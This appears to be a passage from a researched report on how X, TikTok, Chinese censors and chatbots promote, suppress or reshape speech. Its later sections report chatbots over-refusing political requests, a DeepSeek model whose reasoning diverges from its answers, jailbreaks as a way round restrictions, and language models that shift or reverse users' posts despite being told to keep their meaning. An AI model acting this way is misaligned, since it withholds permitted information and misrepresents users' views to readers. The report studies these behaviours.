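Musk's attention may also have raised other accounts. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted since buying the company gained about 1.5 more viewers among the 376 than similar accounts Musk had ignored. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning and 28 left-leaning accounts in the sample, compared with about 48 and 55 expected if politics made no difference. Right-leaning accounts gained the most from the algorithm overall, but this advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for Musk's interactions, verification and how often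 each account posted agitating material, while left-leaning accounts still lost some reach. These are correlations, and Musk may simply have replied to people whose posts were already spreading.

### Badges, labels and filters

X has also sold reach. The code it published in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two, or by four for viewers who already followed the author. But Efstratiou and colleagues found that subscribers' accounts had no more algorithmic reach than comparable accounts without a badge, in feeds collected a month before X published the code. Either the multipliers weren't yet running as published, or doubling a post's score increased its audience by much less than double.

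*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that those multipliers were gone from the code X released in September 2025, but that the ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input. The model could therefore favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore their status, and the release doesn't show which. Anyone could read the size of the earlier boost in the published code, but only X can measure any boost the newer model gives.

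Platforms can use labels to reduce an account's reach as well as increase it. In December 2022, after Musk gave selected journalists access to internal records, Bari Weiss published screenshots of tags that Twitter's previous management had placed on accounts. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns, was on a "Trends Blacklist". The radio host Dan Bongino was on a "Search Blacklist", and the activist Charlie Kirk's account was tagged "Do Not Amplify". Twitter had long denied that it "shadow banned" people for their politics. The screenshots show that staff used these tools on conservatives. Weiss didn't publish how many accounts on each side had the same tags, so it isn't clear from the screenshots whether staff used them more often on conservatives.

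Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code still contained rules named DoNotAmplify, which drop labelled posts. The release does not show how a post gets the label. The search code also contains a filter for accounts with a low reputation score. X calculates that score from who follows whom, and verified accounts start the calculation with the maximum weight.

Published code can also make a feed look more manipulated than the evidence shows. The 2025 release of X's code still contains references to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links to their sites. Bekavac and Mayer found that no running part of the feed reached those filters, which were left over from 2023. The 2023 code also had flags marking whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Efstratiou and colleagues think the company probably used them for testing. The flags show that engineers could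 measure these authors separately, but they don't show that the engineers treated them differently.

X published a rewritten version of its code in January 2026, which the audit doesn't cover.

### Slowed links and heated videos

A platform can penalise a publisher without lowering the ranking of its posts. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* found that X was delaying clicks on links to certain websites by about five seconds. The sites included the *New York Times*, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack, most of which competed with X or had been criticised by Musk. X began to remove the delays within hours of the article. A reader would have blamed a slow website or a bad connection, and the site's operators would have seen only a drop in visitors.

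This case is unusually clear because anybody could time clicks on X's links to different sites, and X's general rules gave no reason why links to the *New York Times* should take longer than links to another newspaper. Demotion in a personalised feed can't be tested as cleanly. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts that often posted links lost reach in the algorithmic feed, but they suspected the cause was an effort to keep users on the platform, which would affect every publisher.

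As AI agents start to read the web for people, their operators can also cut off sources. Bekavac and Mayer describe files that came from a virtual machine used by Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, and were posted online by a third party in September 2026. The agent was told that certain addresses were on a "safety blocklist", including the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. Safety is an unlikely reason to block a news agency, and a dispute over copyright or licensing seems more plausible.

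Forbes reported in January 2023 that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could pick individual videos and push them into users' "For You" feeds until they reached a chosen number of views, a practice employees called "heating". According to an internal document that Forbes obtained, heated videos accounted for about 1% to 2% of all daily views. Staff used the tool to win over celebrities and brands by boosting their videos, and some employees broke the rules by heating their own accounts or those of friends and partners. One such account gained more than 3 million views.

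TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos. It said it did this to diversify what people saw and introduce them to celebrities and new artists. It also said that only a few people in the United States could approve videos for promotion there, and that these made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds. The two percentages could both be correct. If 0.002% of videos collected 1% of views, the average promoted video had 500 times as many views as the average video. This is only an illustration, since the figures may cover different countries and periods, but it shows how a share of videos can make promotion look much smaller than a share of views does.

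In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok moderators had also limited the reach of people they thought likely to be bullied, including disabled users. Some of their videos were visible only in their own country, and others left the For You feed after 6,000 to 10,000 views. TikTok said that this was a temporary measure against bullying and that the approach was wrong. As this case shows, selective demotion need not be hostile. Neither report shows TikTok using the tools for or against a political side, though nothing in how they work would have prevented it.

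### The jump in July 2024

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed Trump on X shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic collected engagement figures from 1 January to 25 October for Musk's account and several other prominent political accounts, including those of Donald Trump Jr. and Tucker Carlson on the right and Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris on the left. Engagement with all the accounts rose sharply in mid-July, and engagement with Musk's rose most.

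| | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth beyond theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The last column divides Musk's growth by that of the others. Musk's views, for example, rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and the others' to 1.57 times theirs, a ratio of 1.52. This removes the effect of anything that lifted everyone equally, such as the election, and leaves a 52% excess in Musk's views unexplained.

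Researchers call a lasting jump of this kind a structural break. To find one, they test whether separate trends before and after a given date fit the data much better than a single trend. A break can point to a ranking change because new software takes effect at once and lasts, while an audience usually grows or shrinks gradually. The abstract of the original report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, suggests "platform-level changes" that affected every account in the study.

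News can also cause an abrupt change. That July, the shooting, the endorsement and the Republican convention all fell within a few days, and Biden withdrew from the race on the 21st. Musk had just become a leading campaigner for Trump, and later donated more than $100 million to a pro-Trump committee. People who had never cared about his posts now had a reason to read them. X's feed promotes whatever people react to, so it would then have spread the posts further without anyone at the company changing a setting.

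Likes per view offer weak evidence that X boosted Musk's posts. If a platform shows a post to people who are less interested in it, its likes per view should fall. Musk's likes per view rose by about 20%, while those of the comparison accounts rose by about 46%. Audiences apparently became keener overall, as one would expect during a dramatic campaign, but Musk's posts also seem to have spread further beyond the people most likely to enjoy them. A multiplier would have that effect, but so would ordinary curiosity about a billionaire who had just taken a political side.

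Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody outside the company can know for certain whether X changed its ranking. X did not answer a request for comment before their article appeared. They found that conservative accounts gained more visibility than progressive ones after July. Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* adds that this pattern grew stronger towards late October, which looks more like an intensifying campaign than a single change.

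X could have used a control group to tell whether the shooting or a new multiplier raised Musk's views in July 2024. Twitter used to keep one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) explains that the company had randomly assigned nearly 2 million daily users to a chronological feed, so its researchers could compare a politician's reach among them with the same politician's reach among users with the algorithmic feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In a similar comparison in July 2024, the shooting would have raised Musk's views in both groups, while a new multiplier would have raised them only among users with the algorithmic feed. Graham and Andrejevic had only total engagement, which combines the two effects.

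### The charge that X favours Democrats

Conservatives have accused X of the opposite bias. In August 2025, Schneider (2025) and two colleagues argued in *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* that X was still boosting Democrats in Congress and holding back Republicans, almost three years after Musk bought it. They held Musk responsible, writing that the previous management and programmers kept on from before the takeover were no longer an excuse. They work for the Media Research Center, an American organisation whose stated mission is to "document and combat the falsehoods and censorship" of the news media, the entertainment media and large technology companies.

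Testing this claim, like the one about Musk, requires some way of knowing what engagement would have been without a boost. A difference in engagement between the parties' politicians isn't enough, and the choice of measure can even reverse the result. For example, if a Democrat with 100,000 followers averages 50,000 views per post and a Republican with 200,000 followers averages 60,000, the Republican has more views but the Democrat has more views per follower (0.5 against 0.3), so each side could use the same data to complain of bias.

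In August 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Posts attacking a government tend to draw more replies than posts defending one, and a feed that rewards replies would have helped Democrats for that reason alone. A *Washington Post* analysis, cited by Graham and Andrejevic, found that posts from Republicans were far more likely to go viral and had received billions more views than those from Democrats. X may have favoured Republicans, or they may have had larger and more active audiences there.

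Audits with test accounts come closer to a fair comparison because the researchers control what each account follows. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) compared feeds around the 2022 midterm elections and reported that the algorithm showed more posts by politicians to every kind of test account, with the largest increase for right-leaning ones. The algorithm also cut the share of election posts shown to left-leaning accounts from about 31% to 25%. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X before the 2024 election. X mostly recommended people from their own side to left- and right-leaning test accounts, and gave balanced ones a roughly even mix. According to Efstratiou and colleagues' summary of that audit, right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure among users who didn't follow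 them.

These studies don't show a general tilt towards Democrats, but they didn't measure members of Congress in 2025. Schneider's charge could be true of that small group and still be hard to detect in a study of the whole feed.

### Sorting people by politics without a label

A platform could treat left and right differently without asking anyone how they vote. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions*, trained a simple recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared, with no information about their politics. The system learned an internal map of users with a dimension that matched their places on the left–right scale and was independent of age and gender.

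A basic recommender gives every user and every post a list of numbers, and predicts that a user will share a post if the two lists match. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, and training moves two users closer together whenever they share the same things. Where sharing follows political lines, one direction on the map comes to separate left from right.

Suppose a system assigns one number to each user and each post, and multiplies them to make its prediction. If Ann has 0.8, Carl has −0.7 and an article on tax has 0.9, the article scores 0.72 for Ann and −0.63 for Carl. The system will recommend it to Ann and not to Carl, although the calculation doesn't use the meaning of "tax". Someone could find out what the numbers mean by checking which end of the scale a few well-known politicians fall at. A rule such as "halve the score of authors above 0.5" would then demote one side of politics,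 even though the code contained no political words.

Faverjon and colleagues also altered the political positions inside their recommender and studied the trade-offs between the political leaning, diversity and relevance of its recommendations. Because they used their own model, the experiment shows that deliberate adjustment is possible, but not that X does it. X does have the kind of data such adjustment would need. Bekavac and Mayer describe its SimClusters system, which sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities and produces similarity scores that X uses to find and rank posts.

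X's 2025 code also has an optional component in which Grok explicitly labels each post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no part of the published ranking that uses it. However, the software can log how many posts of each leaning it has shown to each user, and the auditors couldn't determine whether unpublished systems use those counts.

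Letting a language model rank posts might introduce a political preference that nobody chose. *Polarization by Default* (2026) audited language models asked to pick posts for users. In political content, the models chose left-leaning authors more often than their share of the available posts would predict, although right-leaning authors were the largest group, at 43.4%. The tilt appeared with models from every company tested and with most ways of wording the request, which suggests that it comes from the text they all train on. The researchers could infer the politics of only some of the authors. Most audits of X's feed have found the opposite tilt, so the effect of giving Grok more control over ranking is hard to predict.

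### Whether it matters who gets promoted

Raising or lowering chosen accounts matters little unless people pay attention to who is speaking. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, a study of 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five creators that software had picked to suit their tastes and that they didn't already follow.

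Each person was assigned to creators from one of three groups of 20:

- progressive political commentators, with politics in 77% of their videos
- progressive creators who mostly covered subjects such as food, fashion and comedy, with politics in 20% of their videos
- non-political creators, as a placebo, with politics in 10% of their videos

Most of the second group's policy videos came from a Better Internet Initiative fellowship, which paid the creators to make about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos on subjects such as health costs and climate change. Other participants received similar messages by text and email, and a control group received nothing.

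Some people got only the recommendation. Others were also paid $1 for each creator they followed, or offered $20 every two weeks for passing a quiz about the creators' videos. The quizzes worked far better than the other incentives, so the main results compare people offered quizzes, roughly 360 for each type of creator, with the control and placebo groups. Those offered quizzes reported watching 11 to 15 more videos from each assigned creator than the control group, and their social media use rose by about 10%.

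Following either kind of progressive creator moved people's policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with following non-political ones. Switching on X's algorithm moved people to the right by a similar amount, 0.12. When participants chose causes to receive donations, the share going to liberal rather than conservative causes was about 10 percentage points higher among those following progressive creators than in either the control or the placebo group. People assigned to political commentators also became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Harris. The effects on views were strongest just before the election and weaker in January. Turnout, protest and other forms of participation didn't detectably change.

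The placebo group moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because these participants, who were fairly liberal on average, were spending more time on platforms where conservative material was doing well that autumn. Part of the 0.1 gap comes from this shift, which complicates the main comparison. The donation result is more reliable because it also holds in a comparison with people who received nothing.

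The mostly apolitical creators had about as much influence as the commentators. Based on the study's averages, they each posted about 23 political videos during the experiment, compared with about 148 for each commentator. Participants rated the apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was strongest among people who felt connected to their creators. A platform that wanted to shift opinion might therefore gain more by promoting a popular cook who mentions politics once a month than by promoting a pundit.

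This result may not carry over to a feed. Participants could earn up to $180 over nine quizzes by watching closely, an incentive that a boosted post doesn't offer. A recommendation alone increased viewing only modestly. All the political creators leaned the same way, so the experiment can't show whether conservative ones would have been equally persuasive. Managers of the Better Internet Initiative helped design the study and are among its authors, but only the academics had access to the data.

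On the other hand, real followers choose their creators and may know them for years, so their attachment could be stronger than one formed in four months. Participants also kept watching the progressive creators after the payments stopped. An account that gains followers through a platform's boost can keep them after the boost ends, much as people in the X experiment kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

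## Removing, slowing and drowning out speech in China

On X and TikTok, researchers have had to infer suppression from leaks and unexplained changes in reach. In China, censorship is official policy, and outsiders have measured it directly. The government holds internet companies responsible for what their users post and can fine or close those that don't comply, so the companies employ most of the censors. In the early 2010s, these censors left much criticism online and concentrated on posts that might lead people to act together. Chinese chatbots now follow a similar pattern, though they refuse more.

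### What the censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested whether censors were targeting criticism of the state or any post, critical or not, that could help people act together outside the government's control. The three political scientists wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites during the first half of 2011 and later checked which had been deleted. The software could capture posts before they were removed because the censors read them by hand and usually took up to a day to delete them. About 13% of posts were deleted.

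The team found 87 sudden surges of posting and traced each to an event. Some of the events involved protests, or people who had organised protests before. During three of these, the censors deleted about 80% of posts that took a side, removing posts that supported the government about as often as posts that attacked it. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy and rising food prices, they deleted about 10%, again whichever side the post took.

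The censors left up a post that called the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, shameless and said its officials all had mistresses. They deleted one that condemned a man for setting off bombs in Fuzhou over the demolition of housing, and praised the government's compensation for people who lost their homes. They also deleted many posts about a false rumour that salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with politics but had started a rush to buy salt. Pornography and criticism of the censors were always off limits.

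King and colleagues think the leadership tolerates complaints because they reveal which local officials are unpopular, whereas protests could threaten its hold on power. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a later study of Chinese media censorship, contrasts this explanation with Tai's 2014 argument that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both could be right, since Tai's claim is about news and King and colleagues counted posts by internet users.

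The 2013 study couldn't count posts that sites blocked before publication or that people were too frightened to write. It also didn't cover the arrest of bloggers. King and colleagues suspect that the government cares most about the discussions they couldn't see.

### Posting to see what disappears

Many Chinese sites hold some posts back for checking, so software that collects published posts never finds them. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) avoided this problem by submitting 1,200 posts of their own to 100 sites between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote the posts to resemble real ones, and the team randomly assigned the kind of post each account submitted. Posts about a current protest or similar event were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other news. Whether a post supported or opposed the government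 had no detectable effect on its chance of being censored.

The sites' automatic filters worked badly. Software on 66 of the 100 sites held back at least some posts. It held back 40% of everything the team submitted, and 63% of those posts, about a quarter of all submissions, never appeared. The software seemed to look for keywords, and it held back slightly more posts praising the government than posts attacking it, partly because the word "corruption" came up more often in posts applauding a new anti-corruption policy. Human censors had to make up for the filters by reading posts themselves.

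The team also set up a social media site inside China that only they could use, running the same software that real sites buy. The supplier's staff advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, the team estimated that Chinese companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

To test whether censors were more likely to remove criticism of President Xi Jinping than support for him, researchers collected 82,280 posts about his visit to a steamed-bun shop in December 2013. Censors removed 18% of the critical posts and 14% of the supportive ones, a gap well within the margin of error. These results are more than a decade old, and the rules may have tightened since.

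### Hundreds of millions of invented posts

The government also posts comments of its own. Many Chinese internet users believed that a "50-cent party" of commentators, supposedly paid 50 cents a post, argued for the government under false names. In 2014 a blogger leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people, in which such commentators reported their work. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 of their posts from the emails. Government offices and their employees had written nearly all of these posts, and the team found no sign that the writers were paid by the post.

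About 80% of the commentators' posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and almost none argued with anyone or answered critics. The posts came in bursts, often around protests or dates when officials feared protests. Immediately after riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, in 2013, the office reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to distract people. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the posts' timing and content and could not measure whether anyone was distracted.

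They extrapolated their best-known figure, 448 million invented posts a year across China, from this one district. The archive held 30,215 posts from one year and 202 accounts that existed almost entirely for this work. The team found 829 more accounts by searching for those with ten or fewer followers that had reacted to the local government's posts. To cover all 1,031 accounts, they multiplied 30,215 by 1,031/202, which gives about 154,000 posts, or 0.53 for each internet user in Zhanggong. They applied that rate to Jiangxi, the surrounding province, and then scaled the result up to China's 618 million internet users.

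The last two steps use different counts of Jiangxi's internet users, about 20 million in one and 14.7 million in the other. Using the same count in both would give a total of about 328 million. The method also assumes that other districts behave like Zhanggong, which lies in an early stronghold of the Communist revolution. The true number could easily be half or double the published one.

King and colleagues estimate that 212 million of the posts went onto commercial sites, among about 80 billion others, or roughly 1 in 380. (Their article gives 1 in 178, which is the ratio for all 448 million posts.) Such a small share could hardly hide anything if the posts were spread evenly, so any effect must depend on concentrating them at particular moments.

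In May 2016, the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published an editorial responding to an early version of King, Pan and Roberts (2017). The editorial, which the study describes in an appendix, defended the government's use of online commentators.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding in her 2018 book *Censored*. Fear means threatening people with punishment for what they say or read. In *Molly Roberts on Censored*, an interview with Chen (2020), she explained that such threats work only if people know what is forbidden, and that this knowledge can make them angry or curious. If fear works too well, the government also stops hearing about grievances it could fix. China therefore aims such threats mainly at journalists and prominent users.

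Friction makes information harder to reach. A government can block or slow a website, delete some of the posts on a subject, or push results down a search page. In Roberts's account, flooding is meant to distract people from current events, as the Zhanggong commentators apparently tried to do.

People may not notice slowing or flooding. A slow page looks like a technical fault, as it did when X delayed links to the *New York Times*, and someone reading cheerful posts doesn't know what they would otherwise have seen. Flooding might also make critics believe they are alone, and so contribute to the spiral of silence, but the Chinese studies didn't test that.

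Roberts calls friction and flooding a "tax on information". Anyone determined enough can still reach the information, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection around the blocks. Most people don't bother, because they are busy and not very interested in politics. She told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that internet users are mostly impatient, so small differences in convenience can have a big effect on what they read. According to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China*, she estimates that Twitter had only 1% to 2% of the Chinese market share it would have had without the block.

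Friction works less well when people notice it or badly want what it hides. When China blocked Instagram, many people who had never bypassed censorship started using VPNs to get their photos back. APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, from a Stanford research centre, reports that these users soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites. More people also bypassed censorship during the Covid-19 pandemic, when their safety was at stake.

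Roberts told Chen that her research measures access to information and can't show much about opinion. For evidence on opinion, she pointed to an experiment that gave people VPNs.

### Giving students the uncensored internet

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. Two-thirds of the students received 18 months of free access to software for bypassing censorship. The experiment included about 1,400 students according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, and 1,800 according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*.

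Access alone changed very little. Fewer than 5% of the students who received no further encouragement used the software to read foreign news.

For the first four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students with newsletters about foreign websites, then with news quizzes that offered small cash prizes. Among students given the software, those who were encouraged were 25% more likely to activate it than those who weren't. Their time on the Chinese-language site of the *New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with 12.9 minutes for the newspaper's American subscribers on its main site. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about half showed an interest in paying for access once the experiment was over.

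Their views changed too, compared with students who had not been reading uncensored news:

- They were 42% more likely to know about protests such as those in Hong Kong in 2014.
- On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated China's economic performance 1.25 points lower and its political performance 1.31 points lower.
- They reported 21% less trust in the government.
- They were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad.

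Little of this knowledge spread to other people. If a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate who didn't read foreign news was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question on that event correctly. Using a simple model that included the low demand and the limited spread, Chen and Yang concluded that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained open access. They thought students avoided foreign news because they underestimated its value to them, not out of fear or boredom. Yang told the American Economic Association (2019), "We need to tell people where to look."

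The surveys may overstate the change in attitudes, because students who had received newsletters and prizes for reading foreign news could guess which answers the researchers expected. The browsing records and the students' willingness to pay don't have that weakness. Students at Beijing universities are also unusually well educated, so other people might react differently to the same articles.

### Software that can read a post

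In 2013, human censors had to correct keyword filters that couldn't distinguish praise from complaint, which language models can usually do. Roberts said in 2020 that censorship was already becoming more automated, and that the messaging service WeChat could block images that matched those in a database of banned pictures.

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 examples for a language model meant to flag sensitive content. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, a kind of criticism that censors mostly left up in 2011. The dataset suggests that somebody was trying to replace keyword lists with software that classifies posts by meaning. It doesn't show that censors have become stricter, because TechCrunch didn't establish who had built the system, and flagged posts might be monitored rather than deleted.

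### Chatbots that refuse or change the subject

Chatbots can also withhold information from users. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how chatbots answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which the model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades the question. Soft censorship is harder to notice because the user still gets a fluent reply.

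*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found few refusals but many signs of subtler suppression. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the auditors could compare its reasoning with its answers. The two differed most when a question mentioned the Chinese government or contained a call to action.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether models and the human censors treated the same subjects as sensitive. They gave ten Chinese, American and other models political requests and changed one feature at a time, such as whether the request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when it concerned China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on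 whether it criticised the government, and they refused some requests to help organise peaceful support for the government.

That resembles what King and colleagues found in 2011, except that the models also refused some criticism that didn't involve organising anything, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company has little reason to be precise, since it risks much less punishment for blocking too much than for letting forbidden content through.

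The country's name alone changed the models' answers, so general caution can't explain the result. But Chinese models differ from others in their training data and design, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. The overall gap in refusals between Chinese and other models depended on which models they compared.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) also found large differences between models. It compared how 19 models handled ordinary political claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. For ten models, the rate of compliance with requests was less than 10 percentage points lower for the critical claims. The paper concluded that censorship partly explained the low compliance of models from two Chinese companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical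 claims (83%) than with the ordinary ones (70%).

Anyone watching a website can count deleted posts, but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. A chatbot can also stop speech before anyone has written it, by refusing to draft or translate a text.

### Whether safety research helps censors

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Its methods are what lead a chatbot to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the same methods work equally well for a government that wants a chatbot to refuse questions about a massacre. They describe three stages at which developers can intervene:

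- *Before training*, developers filter the text a model learns from. Filters that remove adult websites can also remove historical events.
- *After the main training*, developers teach the model which answers people prefer and which requests to refuse. Whoever writes the guidelines or picks the people who rate the answers decides what the model favours.
- *While the model is running*, hidden instructions and separate filters steer or stop its answers. This is the cheapest stage to change and the easiest to reverse.

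China already uses all three methods. Its internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This requirement could explain why Chinese chatbots refuse more criticism than censors deleted in 2011. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then, at the last stage, replace it with a refusal.

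The strongest argument against stopping alignment research is that censors don't need it. Ball and Hackemann note that a government can ban the models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones. In China, people reading posts by hand deleted about 80% of the posts on some protests. They could do this because the government can punish companies, and it would keep that power if alignment research stopped. Stopping the research would also make chatbots more useful to criminals and more dangerous to vulnerable users. Ball and Hackemann agree that the research should continue, but they ask for more disclosure of how companies train models, standard tests for censorship and enough competing models that users can switch.

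Their warning still has some force, because better methods make censorship cheaper and harder to escape. A few thousand prompts can do some of the work of thousands of censors. Users can get round a chatbot's restrictions with jailbreaks, prompts worded to slip past them, much as they use VPNs to reach blocked websites. Safety researchers are trying to stop jailbreaks, and if they succeed, people living under censorship will lose this way around it. For now jailbreaks still work, and Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to jailbreak.

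### Countries with independent media and courts

People in democracies are also impatient and often uninterested in politics, so friction and flooding could work there too. But the number of posts that disappear in China does not reliably show what would happen elsewhere, because one government has authority over almost every Chinese site. An American whose posts vanish from one network can use another, talk to a newspaper or go to court. X began to remove its link delays within hours of a newspaper reporting them.

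Chen and Yang's results also probably overstate the effect of hiding a story in a country with a free press. Their students read about events that Chinese media had left out or played down. In a country with a free press, someone whose feed demotes a story can still hear about it on television or from a friend. This may be one reason the feed experiments in the United States found smaller changes in opinion, although the studies used different measures and can't be compared exactly.

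Ball and Hackemann think the American constitution would probably stop the government from ordering AI companies to censor their models, but might protect a company that chose to slant its own. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann also report that the Trump administration pressured companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Informal pressure is harder to challenge in court than a written order, because the company may comply quietly and users may never find out.

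Chinese restrictions can also reach users abroad through the models themselves. A filter on a company's servers affects only people who use that service, but refusals learned in training are copied along with the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research showing that DeepSeek's R1 model censored answers in several languages, and that models trained on its outputs learned to do the same. A developer in Paris could therefore build a product on such a model and pass on restrictions that no French law requires.

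## AI that rewrites and explains other people's posts

A chatbot can affect what people say by refusing to write a text, but also by helping, because it may change the opinion along with the wording. LinkedIn has offered a tool that polishes users' posts, X has a button that makes Grok explain other people's posts, and YouTube shows AI summaries of videos. These are examples of AI-mediated communication, in which an AI edits, summarises or explains messages between people. In tests, language models often shifted posts in a consistent direction. In simulations, the shifts grew as people influenced one another, but nobody has measured that growth on a real network.

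### Nine models edit the same posts

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) write social media posts based on short texts by people. The models either turned a one-sentence argument into a post or improved an existing tweet. The second task resembled what LinkedIn's tool did until the company withdrew it in 2026. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump. The instructions told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

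The researchers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using software that compared it with texts people had already labelled. All nine models shifted posts in one direction on most topics, and usually in the same direction as each other. If a model had only tidied the wording, its changes to the scores would have averaged out at about zero. In their summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that posts became more favourable to causes including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and less favourable to others including atheism and the death penalty.

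Some rewrites reversed a post's position. One user had mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model turned this into a sincere warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction. Google's gemma-3-12b-it turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour of it, but only 0.4% of the posts in favour into posts against it. For OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only model in the test whose weights are not public, the figures were 19% and 1%. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main analysis, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view, and still found the shifts.

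The scoring software agreed with human labels on 93% of the texts about cloning but only 82% of those about feminism, and it might mistake the cheerful tone of AI prose for support. To test the software, the researchers told one model to hold conservative or liberal views before editing. The scores moved as expected, with the shift in favour of abortion weakening and then reversing as the instructions became more conservative. The software therefore detects opinion, but this test can't rule out a smaller error caused by tone. The researchers recommend repeating it with human readers.

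The researchers also asked each model for its own statement on each topic. The correlation between these stated views and the shifts in the views expressed in edited posts was 0.41, so a model's stated views account for only about a sixth of the variation in how it edits. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable, but their edits made posts more religious. Checking a chatbot for bias only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss bias in how it edits other people's posts.

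### What writers let through

A biased edit affects readers only if the writer publishes it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writers would catch such changes. 1,501 British adults each wrote a paragraph on each of three political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or just their rating of the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were tiny. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

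About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing an AI was involved. The AI's version made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the AI had the writer's full paragraph. Most writers had said they wouldn't want an AI to make them seem more extreme.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to prevent this. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme did not change how often they edited or how often they chose the AI's version. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several versions and picking the one that software judged closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version then fell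 from 59% to 49%, so a company that wants people to use its tool has little reason to adopt this fix.

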